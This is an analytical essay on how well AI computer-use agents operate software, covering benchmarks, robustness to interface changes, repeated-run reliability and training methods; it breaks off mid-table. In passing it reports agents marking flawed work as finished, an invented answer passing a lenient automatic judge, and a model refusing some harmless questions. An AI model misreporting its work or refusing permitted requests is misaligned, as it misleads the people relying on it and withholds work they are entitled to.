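OpenAI reports that Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, against roughly 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its partial score was also about seven points higher, so it did not gain speed by giving up accuracy. The times come from simulations of how long the models would take on the offline set. On Mind2Web, a test of web tasks, OpenAI says Astra finishes 1.9 times as fast as Sol, but this figure includes improvements to the harness as well as the model.

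Astra's 40-minute average is less than half the 1.6-hour median that Epoch AI gives for a skilled person, which seems to support Brockman's claim of "superhuman speed". But the comparison favors Astra, because the human figure is the time a person needs to do the task, while Astra's average includes tasks it left unfinished or got partly wrong. Someone may then have to find and correct the errors.

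*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing times only on tasks that both people and agents completed. The agents took 88.3% less time. But some of them work by writing code, so the result reflects AI's speed at computer work in general and only partly its speed at operating a screen.

People were still much faster at operating single controls in the tests by Guan and colleagues, where tasks took them 4.8 seconds on average. Even the fastest combination of model and harness took 3.7 times as long. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap. Both results can be true because an agent has to wait for a model's reply before it can drag a slider, which a person does almost without thinking. In a workflow of an hour or more, people spend much of their time reading and comparing documents, which a model can do very quickly.

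In the office study, which has the most recent figures, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each took 1.5 minutes per task, Terra took 1.9, Opus 5.5 took 7.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5 took 10.4. Artificial Analysis calculated these times by dividing the amount of text each model produced by its output speed. The times exclude page loading, so a user would wait longer.

### What broad competence predicts

If agents are broadly competent at using software, interface noise (pop-ups, delays, moved buttons and other disturbances that leave the task itself unchanged) should lower their success rates only slightly, and by less with each generation of models. For example, if a cookie notice covers the Save button, an agent should close the notice and save the file, as a competent person would, taking only an extra turn or two. Agents should also do nearly as well in an unfamiliar program as in a familiar one of similar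 difficulty.

Broadly competent agents should fail on long tasks mainly because the work is hard, for example because one document among dozens contradicts the others, and rarely because they lost their place in the interface or forgot what they were doing. If a requirement changes halfway through, they should have to redo some of the work, but not fail the whole task. OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes mistook a new instruction for a new goal and lost track of the original request, whereas Astra takes in the change and keeps to the broader task. It also says Astra can troubleshoot problems it sees on the screen.

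OpenAI's best evidence on unfamiliar situations comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out how to solve new environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. However, OpenAI ran the model in its own harness, and Franzen notes that harnesses can make a great difference on this test. NVIDIA, for example, reported a perfect score on the public levels with a system built around existing models. Learning the rules of a new puzzle is also quite different from noticing that an expense form has silently dropped an attachment.

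### Familiar programs in a calm setting

The weakest point in the optimists' case is the choice of tasks. Excel, Word and PowerPoint are among the most widely used programs, and models have probably seen many guides to them in training. In the office study, the files were ready and the brief was short, so the difficulty was in the editing. Few settings would make it easier for an agent to look competent. This also weakens the argument from the failed attempts to make the tasks harder, because they may show only that well-specified office tasks can't be made much harder.

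Steelman Labs, which has its own approach to promote, similarly complains that most benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 suited the agents because they offered largely static environments with clean text and few possible actions. The point about clean text doesn't apply to the office study, where models had to read everything from screenshots.

Agents do far worse when the work is messier. In AA-Briefcase, another test from Artificial Analysis, models carry out projects that would take people several weeks and draw on thousands of files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the files include chat threads, emails and meeting transcripts, and the top model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on just 3% of the tasks. The 98% in the office study excludes its 25 longer banking tasks, which are based on this benchmark and have a median of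 10 source files each. Stronger models also fall short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

An optimist could reply that these tests mostly measure judgment, and that a model, like a person, might operate every program perfectly and still write a poor analysis. On that basis the optimist can fairly claim that agents can use software, but not that they have solved office work, since much of that work is deciding what belongs in the spreadsheet.

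## The case that the competence is shallow

Skeptics doubt even the narrower claim that agents can use software. They think an agent succeeds in Excel largely because its model has met so much Excel before, and that it would do much worse in a program it had never seen. Few critics make the whole argument, but its parts fit together like this:

1. Agents earn their high scores in clean, familiar settings.
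2. Small changes that people ignore make agents fail.
3. An agent that understood the software would cope with those changes.
4. So the scores mainly measure familiarity.
5. Scaling up the same method will therefore not produce general agents.

Tests can check the first two points fairly directly. The third depends on what counts as understanding, and the fifth is a forecast.

### An Illusion of Progress?

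The best early evidence for the first premise came from Xue and colleagues in April 2025. The developers of OpenAI's Operator and of the open-source agent Browser Use were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, then the most widely used test on live websites. The team suspected the test was easy. It covered only 15 sites, and a language model had written many of its tasks. The team built a deliberately crude agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there, doing nothing else on the site. It solved 51% of a random sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

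The marking was lenient too. WebVoyager's automatic judge read the agent's closing message, so an agent that invented an answer could pass.

Xue and colleagues built their own test, Online-Mind2Web, from 300 tasks. They kept 167 from the older Mind2Web collection, chosen to be as varied as possible, rewrote another 24, took 34 from a related live test and wrote 75 new ones for busy websites. They graded the tasks by the number of steps a person needed: up to five for the 83 easy tasks, six to ten for the 143 medium ones, and eleven or more for the 74 hard ones. One hard task, cited by Magnus Müller in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, is to book a family of three the cheapest trip from New York to San Francisco, with flights, a rental car and a hotel that has a spa and free breakfast. The crude search agent solved about half of the easy tasks it tried, but only 3%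 of the hard ones.

The team started each of six agents on the right website and told it not to use Google. At least two people judged every run. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 56.3%. The other four completed between 28% and 30.7%. SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, had the highest score of those four, slightly ahead of Browser Use at 30%.

The comparison with SeeAct is weaker evidence against computer-use agents than it seems. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* lists GPT-4o as the model behind SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E, so their nearly equal scores suggest that newer harnesses had added little to the same model. Operator and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used newer models, did about twice as well.

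The fall from 90% reflects the combined effect of harder tasks, stricter marking and the ban on Google, so the study also doesn't show that small changes defeat agents. It does show that the earlier scores were inflated, which is enough to support the first premise.

The errors give mixed support to the rest of the argument. Of Operator's errors, 57.7% involved filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range. But Operator also rechecked the task's requirements, restored filters it had missed and used Ctrl+F to search within pages, which is hard to explain as blind repetition. It was slow, taking 2.6 times as many steps as a person and up to 44 minutes on difficult tasks. The other agents fit the skeptics' description better. They relied on keyword searches, and when something interrupted them, they often gave up or repeated the same action.

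### Agents nearly solve Online-Mind2Web

Scores on the same 300 tasks have since risen to about 97%. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, from the company that now runs the test's human evaluation, puts Handoff, an agent from a company called Hark, in first place. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* had it in the lead in August 2026. The table gives success rates in percent, with a dash where the sources give no figure:

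| System | Who judged | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct with GPT-4o | People | 60.2 | 25.2 | 8.1 | 30.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | People | 90.4 | 49.0 | 32.4 | 56.3 |
| Operator | People | 83.1 | – | – | 61.3 |
| Yutori Navigator, November 2025 | People | 90.1 | 76.2 | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI, method unpublished | – | – | – | 93.0 |
| Browser Use Cloud | Browser Use's own AI judge | – | – | – | 97.0 |
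| Yutori Navigator n1.5 | People | 100 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 97.3 |
| Hark Handoff | People | 100 | 95.0 | 100 | 97.7 |

Agents used to score much lower on hard tasks than on easy ones, but that gap has nearly closed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58 points lower on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, while Handoff completed all of the hard ones.

There are reasons to discount some of the scores. Results vary a lot by judge. Human reviewers gave Navigator 78.7%, but WebJudge, the benchmark's automatic judge, gave it only 64.7%. Müller, who runs Browser Use, reached 97% by having a coding agent repeatedly revise the company's harness and test each version. He says this process tends to overfit to single tasks, and that he spent much of his time rejecting fixes that did so. He also held back some tasks from the process and reports gains on other datasets. Training on the benchmark's tasks could also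 inflate scores, although the OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University lab behind the leaderboard, asks developers not to do it.

The harness alone can make a large difference to a model's score. On Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, GPT-5 scores 42.3% in the SeeAct harness and 32.0% in the other harness. Princeton has stopped adding models, so we can't tell from its leaderboard how the 2026 models would do in a plain harness.

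Even if we discount the scores generously, agents can clearly now do ordinary tasks on popular live sites. This weakens the first premise, because live sites change without notice and interrupt visitors. Xue and colleagues named unexpected pop-ups as one of the main reasons failed runs dragged on, and an agent that scores 97% must get past most of them. However, the tasks have been public since 2025, and the test leaves out sites with strong protection against bots. WebVoyager also looked nearly solved until someone built a harder test, though agents caught up with that one in only about 16 months.

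Fresh tasks avoid part of this problem. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people wrote their own tasks, watched two anonymous agents attempt each one and voted for the better one. The platform collected 2,201 usable votes on 12 agents. The agents ranked differently on tasks that resembled OSWorld's than on tasks that didn't, and the team concluded that fixed benchmarks often overestimate agents.

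CoACT-1's results fit that conclusion. It scored 60.8% on OSWorld-Verified but completed 41.8% of the users' tasks, though the second figure is based on only 110 votes. Claude Sonnet 4 did better on the users' tasks, completing 52.0% of them after scoring 43.9% on OSWorld-Verified. Some agents had apparently adapted to the benchmark more than others, so the results don't support the claim that familiarity with it inflated every agent's score.

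### Small changes and understanding

The second premise often rests on anecdotes. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Cal Newport describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying and failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. A single run can't show how common such failures are.

*GUI-Perturbed* (2026) is more systematic because it varies the screen's appearance and the instruction's wording separately, so a loss of accuracy can be traced to one or the other. Models that scored over 85% on standard grounding tests did worse when the page was at 70% zoom. Accuracy fell by 27 to 56 percentage points when the instruction located its target relative to something else, as in "the button below the search box".

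These are big losses from changes that would hardly trouble a person. But the researchers retrained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the small model that did far worse than GPT-5.4 in *ComponentBench*, so leading models may not share its weaknesses. Some agents are also less fragile than others. *RealGUINoise* (2026) found that visual noise reduced Browser Use's performance by 41.4% and that of Anthropic's agent by only 6.6%.

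*OS-Omni* (2026), a November benchmark of long workflows, adds more recent support, observing that people cope well with small variations in an interface while agents remain brittle. But its examples for agents are crowded layouts, having to remember information for a long time, unfamiliar shortcuts and checking that a file was saved. Several of these are real difficulties for people too.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) most directly states the third premise, that understanding would survive such changes. It argues that agents that learn from demonstrations carry out fixed sequences of steps and can't recover when the interface changes, because they never formed an internal model of how it behaves. An agent with such a model would predict that a Save button still saves after a redesign. The paper's claim is a proposed explanation rather than a measured result, and it applies less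 well to agents that also learn by trial and error.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argues more broadly in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (2025) that agents run on mimicry and "have no concept of what it means to delete a database".

The idea goes back to a 1998 experiment that Marcus described to Communications of the ACM. He trained small neural networks to output whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled new even numbers but failed on odd ones. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place. A person who understood the rule "repeat the number" would have had no trouble. Today's models were trained on far more data, which leaves fewer gaps of this kind, but the experiment shows how a system can look competent until it is tested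 outside the range of its training.

The third premise is weak because an agent can fail for reasons other than a lack of understanding. Zooming out makes buttons smaller, and harnesses often shrink the screenshot again before the model receives it. A model that can explain what Save does may still be unable to detect the button. *GUI-Perturbed* also found that fine-tuning on altered screens didn't close the gaps, while reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate clicks seemed to help more. If better training can reduce a weakness, that weakness is poor evidence that the whole approach is wrong.

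### Today's agents and the whole approach

Critics often conflate the claim that today's agents are shallow with the claim that no agent built mainly on a large language model will ever be much better. Today's agents could be shallow even if later ones built the same way turn out to be much better.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, accepted the first claim without the second. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that agents "can't do computer use" and were poor at anything far from what exists on the internet. Yet he thought the problems could be solved in about ten years. Karpathy had worked on an early OpenAI agent that used a keyboard and mouse on web pages, and he thinks it failed because it had no language model to build on. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 he was delegating at least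 80% of his coding to agents, which is a large change, but in coding rather than computer use.

Marcus holds both claims. He expects reliable agents to need explicit symbols and rules alongside neural networks, as well as rich models of the world. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he argues that AI companies have quietly begun adding symbolic methods, for instance in Claude Code. This makes his forecast harder to test, because he could credit an agent's success to those methods. Müller's biggest gain, for example, came from letting the agent write Python to extract data from web pages. Marcus might therefore not count Browser Use's 97% as a success for pure language models.

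Steelman Labs calls larger models and more tokens "a dead end", but for a different reason. It thinks the models lack the quick hand-eye control that interfaces require. The company is developing a separate component to provide that control, so it has a commercial interest in the diagnosis.

Newer results have overtaken both headline figures in Steelman Labs' July 2026 post. The first was 20.6%, then the best completion rate on OSWorld 2.0. Even the lower of Claude Opus 5's two maximum-effort results on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard is more than ten points higher. The second was 26.2%, the best score on Agents' Last Exam. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9%, and GPT-6.2 Astra has scored slightly higher. But v1.1 is a different version of the test, and many of the agents ran in coding harnesses, so these scores are weak evidence of how well agents click through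 an interface. Steelman Labs' remaining evidence is WebGames, a set of simple tasks that need ordinary reaction time and motor control. People succeed on them more than 95% of the time, and models do far worse. The company says larger models don't narrow this gap, but gives no scores by model size.

Yu Su, a co-author of *An Illusion of Progress?*, offers a third reason. Su (2025), in *Computer Use*, describes every website as a small world with its own rules. Shops differ in whether they ask for an address before or after payment, and forms differ in whether they check the postcode at once or only on submission. Su thinks it implausible that a single fixed model could capture all this, and favours systems with separate parts that keep learning while in use. Su's claim is much weaker than Marcus's, because it leaves open how far reinforcement learning could go. Su also wrote that many uses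 would need success rates of about 95%, at a time when agents were scoring 30–60% on academic benchmarks. Agents have since exceeded 95% on at least one benchmark, Online-Mind2Web.

### Predictions for newer models

If the competence is shallow, newer models should improve much more on familiar tests than on unfamiliar ones. A model that does well in Excel should do far worse in an obscure program that people find equally easy, and the gap should persist across model generations. GPT-6 Astra, despite its high score on the ScreenSpot-Pro grounding test, should still lose tens of points when an instruction identifies a button by its neighbours. Training an agent to close cookie notices should do little to help it with other interruptions.

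Such tests need a human comparison. If people also lose 20 points on the altered version, the task has become harder, and a similar drop by an agent isn't evidence that its competence is shallow. The tests also need tasks that developers haven't seen. Agents' Last Exam releases new public tasks about every six months and keeps others private, so if agents' competence is shallow, they should score lower on the private tasks than on public ones of equal difficulty.

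The claim about the whole approach depends more on whether failures fade as models improve than on how many remain today. Marcus predicted in early 2025 that agents able to do a huge share of knowledge work would not arrive that year or in the next two, and probably not this decade, except in narrow uses. Su's question of whether a model that learned in simulated environments can cope with quite different real ones is easier to test sooner. If a new general model could do so without extra parts or training for each interface, Su's doubts about single models would look mistaken.

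## The case that agents are able but unreliable

Some researchers agree with the optimists that agents can use software, and with the skeptics that agents are too inconsistent to depend on. An agent might file an expense report perfectly on Monday and send an identical one to the wrong manager on Tuesday. It can clearly file expense reports, but its owner still has to watch it.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, gives the fullest statement of this view. It divides reliability into four parts, using ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering. A reliable agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, keeps performing well when conditions change, signals when it is likely to fail, and does little damage when it fails. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish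 reliability, which concerns the nature of an agent's failures, from accuracy, which concerns how often it fails.

*Humanity's First Exam*, by a Google team (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), draws a similar distinction for models that answer questions. It separates a model's ceiling, which is what it can get right at least once, from its floor, which is what it gets right every time.

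### Measuring repeated success

To measure consistency, researchers run an agent n times on the same task and count its successes, c. From those runs they estimate two chances for k tries:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), the chance that at least one of the k tries succeeds
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), the chance that all k tries succeed

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in five of six runs, pass@4 is 1, because any four of the six runs include a success. But pass^4 is 5/15, or a third. A benchmark averages each figure over its tasks. When k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

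Suppose two agents each try 100 tasks eight times, and both succeed in 90% of their runs. The first has an independent 90% chance of success on every run. Its chance of completing a given task all eight times is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, but it will almost certainly complete every task at least once. The second always completes the same 90 tasks and always fails the other ten, so it completes 90% of tasks all eight times and the same 90% at least once. An ordinary benchmark run wouldn't distinguish the two agents, because both would score about 90%.

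Reliability also has more than one definition. The steady agent scores 90% on pass^8 and the erratic one 43%. Rabanser and colleagues instead calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate on it, and average the results. The steady agent then gets a perfect 1 and the erratic one 0.64. An agent that failed every task would also get 1, because the measure is designed to assess consistency separately from success rate. The "reliability" score in *RealGUINoise* is misleadingly named, because it counts a task as done if any of three runs succeeds and so measures the agent's best performance.

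### Repeated runs on the desktop

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on the same OSWorld tasks. Agent S3 with GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten tries, but only about 36% all ten times. It therefore completed about 42% of the tasks on some tries but not others. This is the best evidence in computer use that agents are able but unreliable, and it also helps explain why picking the best of several attempts raises scores.

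The agent failed the remaining 22% of tasks every time. In a three-run test, the same combination failed about 42% of its runs, so the tasks it never completed probably account for about half of its failures. Some of those tasks may have faulty checks.

The three-run results, in percent, show the same mixture. The "if random" column is my calculation of the score if a model had the same independent chance of success on every task:

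| Model | One try | All three tries | All three, if random | All three, clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 57.6 | 45.4 | 19.1 | 57.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 34.6 | 67.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8 | 35.7 | 13.1 | 38.2 |

All three models did far better than random failure would allow, so much of their failure must fall on particular tasks.

For the last column, the team rewrote the instructions to spell out what the grading script would accept, and GPT-5 gained 12 points. Some apparent inconsistency therefore comes from vague requests, which might also trouble a human assistant, though a good one would ask for clarification. An agent may choose one sensible reading on one run and another on the next, but the grader accepts only one.

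Randomness in a model's choice of words explains only some of its inconsistency. Removing that randomness made two small open models more consistent but made a third, Qwen3-VL-8B, less so. The share of tasks Qwen3-VL-8B completed on all three tries fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. Reusing a plan drawn from earlier runs also had mixed effects. After two rounds, GPT-5's share rose from 57.6% to 65.1%, while Claude's fell by about one percentage point.

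The computer also varies between runs. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *GUI-HARVEST* that even after a clean reset, the opening screenshots differed in details such as the clock and notifications. A slow window or a leftover selection can change what a click does, and a small early difference can lead the agent to take different actions from then on. In one pair of runs, the agent took the same first four steps, but the runs diverged at the fifth and ended with opposite scores.

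Yang and colleagues ran six models three times each on 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks. Depending on the model, between 11.8% and 20.4% of tasks received both a zero and a positive score. GPT-5 had such mixed results on 12.4% of tasks, and its average score was 55.2%. If we treat each score as a pass or a fail, a task with mixed results fails in one or two of its three runs. Mixed results then account for only four to eight of the roughly 45 points that GPT-5 lost, and the rest came from tasks that it failed every time. Those consistent failures probably overstate how much GPT-5 is unable to do, because the agents had only 15 steps, and a task that needs 20 will fail on every run.

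The pattern is even clearer on harder work. *DeskCraft* (2026) tested Kimi K2.6 on a sample of professional desktop workflows. The agent completed 28.7% of them on a single try and 45.6% at least once in six tries. If it had failed at random at the single-try rate, it would have completed about 87% at least once. The agent was able but unreliable on some of these workflows, but it failed more than half of them on all six tries.

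### Steady failures in office work

Some failures of much stronger agents seem systematic rather than random. In the office study by Artificial Analysis, four models (GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro) had 29% to 54% of each model's losses on items that the model got wrong on every attempt.

Chance is unlikely to produce this pattern. Terra scored 98%. If each item had an independent 2% chance of going wrong, only 2% of the points lost across two attempts would come from items missed both times, and the share would be even smaller with more attempts. A share of 29% or more means that something about those items reliably causes the model to fail. Terra lost most of its points on the two line-following tasks, which looks like a gap in ability.

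The four models have both consistent and erratic failures, and neither kind is negligible. Artificial Analysis concludes that retries don't help much because the failures are relatively consistent, which seems a little too strong. The other 46% to 71% of the losses fell on items that the model got right at least once, so always picking the best attempt could have recovered many of those points.

### The ceiling and the floor

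Kelly and colleagues tested whether models could be trusted with questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 families of four similar questions, 544 in all, and asked each of 18 models every question six times. The models had no tools and answered in a single turn, so the study tests the models behind agents and not computer use.

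Each model gives 16 answers per family of questions, four to each question. The ceiling is the chance that at least one of the 16 is right, and the floor is the chance that all of them are. The top five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try and had a ceiling of 100%, but their floors ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on a single try and had a floor of 63.0%, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

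Extra reasoning mostly raised the floor. Gemini 4 Carbon's floor rose from 63.1% at low effort to 80.5% at high effort, while its ceiling stayed at 100%. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these questions because they lack the ability to answer them.

But the ceiling is very generous. If a model always miscounts the mugs in one picture and always counts correctly in the other three, its ceiling for that family is 100% and its floor is zero, even though it never changes its answer. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest floor, is nearly as consistent on the questions it still gets wrong. It answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% all four times, so repeating a question hardly ever changed the result. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect floor came from questions that a model missed all six times.

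These consistent failures were often specific to one version of a question, so they don't necessarily reflect a missing skill such as counting. A model that failed one version was only slightly more likely to fail the others in its family. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. A model can therefore fail consistently at something too narrow to predict from the type of task.

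The test exaggerates how often models fail on everyday questions, because the team kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong. It also lacks a human baseline for repeated answers. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try. At that rate, a person would get four different questions all right only about 68% of the time if each answer were independent, and nobody tested whether people would give 16 correct answers in a row.

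### Retries, votes and human checks

If an erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on each task and someone can tell when it has failed, a second try raises the success rate to 99%. A steady agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks stays at 90%, because it fails the same tasks again when given the same instructions. To improve, it needs a better model, a different tool or more information.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested two kinds of help by allowing up to five retries. When the agent learned only that it had failed, GPT-5's score on all three runs rose from 45.4% to 55.7%. When a simulated user also explained what was wrong, it rose to 63.2%. Kimi K2.5's score rose from 35.7% to 49.6% with the first kind of help and to 63.4% with the second. Many failures that looked permanent could therefore be corrected with an explanation, but the simulated user had access to the grading results,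 which users in an ordinary office would not have.

Voting works without anyone spotting the failure, but only if the errors vary. A majority of three attempts by the erratic agent is correct about 97% of the time, while the steady agent gains nothing. Voting can even lower accuracy. If an agent gets a task right 40% of the time and otherwise makes the same mistake, a majority of three is right only about 35% of the time. Voting also suits questions better than actions. Three agents can each read an invoice total and compare answers, but if all three pay the invoice, the supplier gets paid three times. Retries carry the same risk unless the first attempt can be undone.

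Consistent failures are usually easier for a person checking the work to manage than random ones. If an agent always fails on scanned receipts, an accountant can do those by hand and let it handle the rest, but if it fails on a random tenth of receipts, the accountant has to check all of them, since agents usually report flawed work as finished. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. The advantage of consistent failures depends on recognising them in advance. It is greatest for a company that runs the same workflow every day, and much smaller when each request is new and the agent's gaps are as narrow as those Kelly and colleagues found.

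### Whether accuracy will be enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that it matters how agents fail, because current agents are far from perfect. They are responding to the objection that developers could make agents reliable simply by improving accuracy, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. They accept this reasoning for a perfect agent.

Their evidence covers 15 models released over about two years. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, five times each. Accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Models became better at matching their stated confidence to their results, but their consistency hardly improved. Larger models were sometimes less consistent than small ones, perhaps because they had more ways to approach a task. These tests didn't require agents to operate a screen, and 26 customer-service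 tasks is a small sample.

The scores from *Humanity's First Exam* are more encouraging. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the single-try score rose by about 8 points and the floor by 24. Part of the floor's larger gain is arithmetic, since a score that requires 16 correct answers rises quickly as errors become rarer. Still, users care about getting correct work every time, and higher accuracy clearly helped with that.

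The accuracy an agent needs depends on the job. Rabanser and colleagues think unsupervised, high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable errors stop mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. They acknowledge that a straight-line projection of their data would reach full reliability in about three years, but they reject it because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

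Current desktop tests are too small to show that an agent is highly reliable. To be 95% confident that an agent's success rate is at least 99.9%, a tester would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Three runs of each of OSWorld's 369 tasks total only 1,107.

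## What produced the gains

Between 2024 and 2026, developers improved computer-use agents by teaching models to find buttons more precisely, training them by trial and error on working software, writing better harnesses and letting agents take more steps. The underlying models also became better at reading images and reasoning. The relative contributions matter because better reasoning should help in an unfamiliar program, while practice in one office suite may not. The best evidence comes from comparing pairs of runs that differ in only one respect, though few pairs are perfectly matched.

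### Finding the right place to click

Even with a perfect plan, an agent fails if it clicks in the wrong place. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests this skill, called grounding, separately from planning. People with at least five years' experience of professional programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and Excel captured their screens during ordinary work, wrote an instruction for each screenshot and marked the target with a box. The test has 1,581 instructions from 23 applications, and a model passes if the point it returns falls inside the box. The boxes cover 0.07% of the screen on average, compared with 2.01% in the older ScreenSpot test.

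OpenAI's GPT-4o hit 0.8% of the targets, while the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, hit 18.9%. Developers had trained specialised models like OS-Atlas-7B on large sets of screenshots in which each example paired a description, such as "Save button", with a position.

Part of the problem was the size of the images. Li and colleagues let OS-Atlas-7B make a first guess, cropped the area around it and asked again. Accuracy rose to 40.2% without further training. It reached 48.1% when GPT-4o suggested where to look, for example by reasoning that a "new" button is usually near "delete". GPT-4o could hardly ever give correct coordinates, but it evidently knew a good deal about how screens are laid out. Even this guided search found only 22.4% of icons, compared with 64.1% of targets with text. The meanings of icons in professional software rarely appear in the web data that many models learn from.

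Better training helped too. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to teach models to narrow their focus in stages. It needed 18,500 examples, while some competing models had used about ten million. The method improved on a general model's baseline of 26.8% by 11.9 points, and reached 52.8% starting from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model already trained for interfaces. These gains come from the training and the focusing tools together.

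Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro have since risen above 90%:

| System | Help during the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.8% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | None | 18.9% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | Second look at a cropped area | 40.2% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | Search guided by GPT-4o | 48.1% |
| GUI-Spotlight | Narrows its focus in stages | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Not stated | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 76.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 87.3% |
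| GPT-6 Astra | None | 92.7% |

GPT-5.2's score, taken from LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot Pro* page, is almost ten points higher than that of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.2 may have had a tool to enlarge parts of the image, whereas OpenAI reports the scores for Sol and Astra without tools. The 15.8-point gain from Sol to Astra is therefore a fairer measure of progress than any comparison with GPT-5.2.

Results for OpenAI's o3 suggest that more accurate clicking lets agents complete many more tasks. In the OSWorld-Verified results that Yutori reproduces, o3 completed 23.0% of the tasks when it had to supply its own coordinates and 51.0% when Jedi-7B, a small grounding model, turned its descriptions into positions. Both runs allowed 100 steps, and neither used code or an accessibility tree. The harnesses differed, so the grounding model may not account for the whole improvement, but inaccurate clicking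 probably kept o3 from completing about half of the tasks it could otherwise do.

In Artificial Analysis's study, five recent models lost no points to clicking errors in ordinary office software, so grounding can't contribute much more there.

### Learning from recordings and from practice

Early interface models learned mainly by imitation. In July 2025 XLANG Lab concluded that UI-TARS and OpenCUA, then the most successful models with published technical details, owed their success primarily to large collections of recorded human computer use. OpenCUA-32B, for example, scores 34.8% on OSWorld-Verified at 100 steps, compared with 3.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the general Alibaba model it started from.

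Sun and colleagues point out that imitation usually needs many recordings and produces agents that can't correct themselves, so their errors accumulate. With reinforcement learning, the agent instead attempts a task on working software and learns from the result. A common method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task.

Suppose an agent tries eight times to export a report as a PDF. Two attempts succeed and get a reward of 1, and six fail and get 0. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The "advantage" of each attempt is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation:

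- for a success, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- for a failure, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training makes the actions in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the six failures less likely. A limit called clipping stops the method from rewarding very large changes in probability, which limits how much one lucky group of attempts can change the model.

With this method, the agent learns most from tasks it completes only some of the time. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the attempts provide no training signal. If seven succeed, the single failure gets an advantage of about −2.65 and each success gets about +0.38. The method also gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so a pointless click in a successful run becomes more likely along with the useful ones. Only repetition over many attempts corrects this.

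This practice requires thousands of tasks that a computer can reset and mark. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to make them. One agent builds a starting state and a correctly finished state. Another writes the checker without seeing the first agent's scripts, because an agent that does both jobs tends to check for its own construction steps rather than whether the task was done. The two agents revise their work until the checker can tell the two states apart, and further tests then remove ambiguous or impossible tasks. This produced 32,112 tasks in 16 desktop programs and 94 imitation web applications.

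The team trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on about a third of these tasks, using a variant of GRPO that clips changes in the probability of a whole attempt. The scores, in percent, were:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified before | OSWorld-Verified after | WebArena before | WebArena after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
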